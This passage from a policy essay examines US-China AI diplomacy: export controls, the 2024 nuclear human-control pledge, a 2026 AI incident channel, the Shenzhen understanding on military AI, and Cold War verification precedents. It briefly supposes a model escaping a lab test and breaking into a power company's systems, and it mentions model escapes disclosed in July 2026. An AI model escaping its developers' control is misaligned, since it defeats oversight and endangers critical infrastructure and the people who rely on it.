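There are some signs of American leverage. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that China was looking to forestall new tariffs and export controls at the May 2026 meeting in Beijing, so it might offer something in return. In the summer of 2025, the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software as part of a deal in which China eased the flow of rare earths. Export controls can therefore help win concessions, although the concession in that case involved rare earths. There is no public case of China accepting a limit on AI in return for chips, and the shortage of H200 orders suggests that chips may be losing their value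 as an inducement.

The Shenzhen summit is the best test so far of whether chip export controls prevent agreements on AI. The United States tightened the controls immediately beforehand, yet the two leaders still reached a modest understanding on military AI. They made no breakthrough on the controls, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The controls could still hinder a more demanding agreement. For example, China might see a limit on the computing power each country devotes to AI as a way of making its disadvantage permanent.

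The controls and the AI talks are also connected through the officials who handle them. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) cites China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent, rather than the defence secretary, has been the main American spokesman for the dialogue. This arrangement makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on trade, but it may also allow a tariff dispute to interrupt the AI talks.

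### Nuclear weapons, 2024

| Understanding | What text exists | Binding? | How either side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | A sentence in each government's summary of a meeting | No | Only with access to the other's nuclear command systems |
| Channel for AI incidents, September 2026 | Similar points in separate American and Chinese statements | No | Test messages would show that the line works, but not that the other side reports honestly |
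| Military crisis communications, September 2026 | A commitment to conclude a memorandum | No, and the memorandum was still to come | By seeing whether the other side answers in a crisis |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Bessent's description in a television interview | No | No method proposed |

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, but they signed nothing.

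The Pentagon had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, so the new development was China's agreement. China had not made a similar joint statement with the United States before.

The promise covers very little of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. A computer could still sort radar warnings, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend a response. A human would technically still be in control even if the president had just a few minutes to accept or reject that recommendation.

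Checking the promise would mean inspecting the systems each country protects most carefully. An enemy who knew how launch orders travel could try to block them, so this is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The two governments avoided it by not including any inspections in the agreement.

### The incident channel

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Specialists consulted by Stanford University's DigiChina project for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how much the new channels for dialogue would achieve.

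The results came in September, when Xi made a state visit to Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the agreed points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), including an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House's own version called the subject "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout its English text. The terms could differ because the two governments published separate statements instead of signing one document, but the difference hardly matters in practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without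 a formal AI agreement.

A channel like this could be useful. Suppose a model escapes from a Chinese company's test and breaks into an American power company's computers. If the Chinese government warns American officials within the hour, they are less likely to mistake the accident for an attack.

But the warning would also tell Washington that the Chinese company had lost control of its model, and perhaps how. If the model belonged to the army, Chinese officials might prefer to say nothing. The channel lets each government choose what to reveal, which is probably why both could accept it.

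The announcements left out most of the practical details. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions this agreement after its eight numbered results and does not connect it with AI. The memorandum would still matter for AI, because a drone that behaves unexpectedly could start the kind of crisis the memorandum is meant to contain.

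Earlier military channels failed when relations were bad. China cancelled several of them in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. However, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September agreements' emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)).

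### Human involvement in military action

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", AsiaOne reported.

Those two descriptions differ greatly. If humans must take part in any military decision, navies could no longer let ships' defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically, as they have for decades. If the rule covers only major actions, it would not restrict most autonomous weapons. Bessent went on to say that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement, so the narrower meaning is more likely.

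Even the narrower version could mean several things. A general's approval of an offensive could count as human involvement, even if the drones under his command then chose thousands of targets by themselves. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires human judgment, so the United States would have to change little or nothing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

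Verification would be harder than for almost any earlier weapons agreement. Investigators could not tell from a crater whether a person or a program had ordered the attack. Command system records might show who approved it, but a government could alter them, and no army would willingly give them to an enemy during a war.

Trump described the result more loosely. He told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulations to control the technology and would not allow them. He had also resisted new curbs in September, when Xi urged safeguards during his visit (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). Trump's stated reason was to preserve American leadership, which is the race argument again and concerns commercial AI as much as weapons.

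### Did the November dialogue take place?

The leaders certainly discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is much less clear whether their officials held the separate dialogue both governments had scheduled for November.

On November 10, Bessent said in prepared remarks that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". A week later, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. AsiaOne and BigGo Finance cover the summit's AI results but do not mention a separate meeting between officials. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced that meeting.

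A comparison of American and Chinese pre-release tests would matter for commercial regulation because it could affect civilian products, which the understandings on weapons do not. If testers from both countries agreed on what counts as a dangerous cyber ability, each government would find it easier to ask its own companies for the same checks. The two governments would also have to decide how much to reveal, and the United States has kept its own testing framework secret from the American public.

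### Shared danger and the Cold War

Military rivalry can also help governments agree if both fear a war neither wants. In the illustrative example, suppose that fear of an accidental war raises the value of mutual restraint from 10 to 40. The agreement is then worth 40 − 70q, or 33 at q = 0.1, so it is still clearly worthwhile after the loss of secrets worth 7.

The usual precedent for the AI channel is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American and Soviet leaders came close to nuclear war while their messages took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the AI channel to this "red telephone". The link actually used teleprinters, because written messages were less open to misunderstanding than speech.

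That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory. They left out underground tests, which their instruments could not always tell from earthquakes. The United States had wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government, which suspected spying, would accept no more than three. The governments were afraid enough to sign a treaty, but they still had not agreed on inspections, and underground testing went on for decades.

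Later negotiators did find ways to inspect without learning too much. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet Union's SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different arrangement of warheads. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a neutron detector to tell the two apart without opening the missile and studying its warheads.

Inventing something similar for AI would help a serious agreement more than another summit would, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make this difficult. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, give three differences: private companies lead AI development, the product is digital, and it changes so quickly that a treaty could be out of date before diplomats finish it. Inspectors could count the chips, because they are physical, but a count would not show what the chips were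 used for.

China's position also limits how far the nuclear precedent applies to AI. The Soviet Union accepted large nuclear treaties after it had roughly caught up with the United States. China has declined to join such treaties while its arsenal is much smaller, and it may also resist AI agreements while it has fewer advanced chips. The nuclear treaties have not lasted well. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

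There has also been no AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. The model escapes that labs disclosed in July 2026 alarmed officials but did not lead to a military confrontation. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts told ABC News in September that AI was a shared risk for the two countries, but that competition loomed over it. The September agreements could owe as much to the wider improvement in relations, which also produced tariff cuts and a loan of pandas, as to concern about AI.

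Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for treaties on military AI, and point to confidence-building measures, in which governments share information without accepting limits. The incident channel is one such measure. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could publish the November understanding and define "major military actions" without exposing any secrets, so fear of inspection would not explain a failure to do so.
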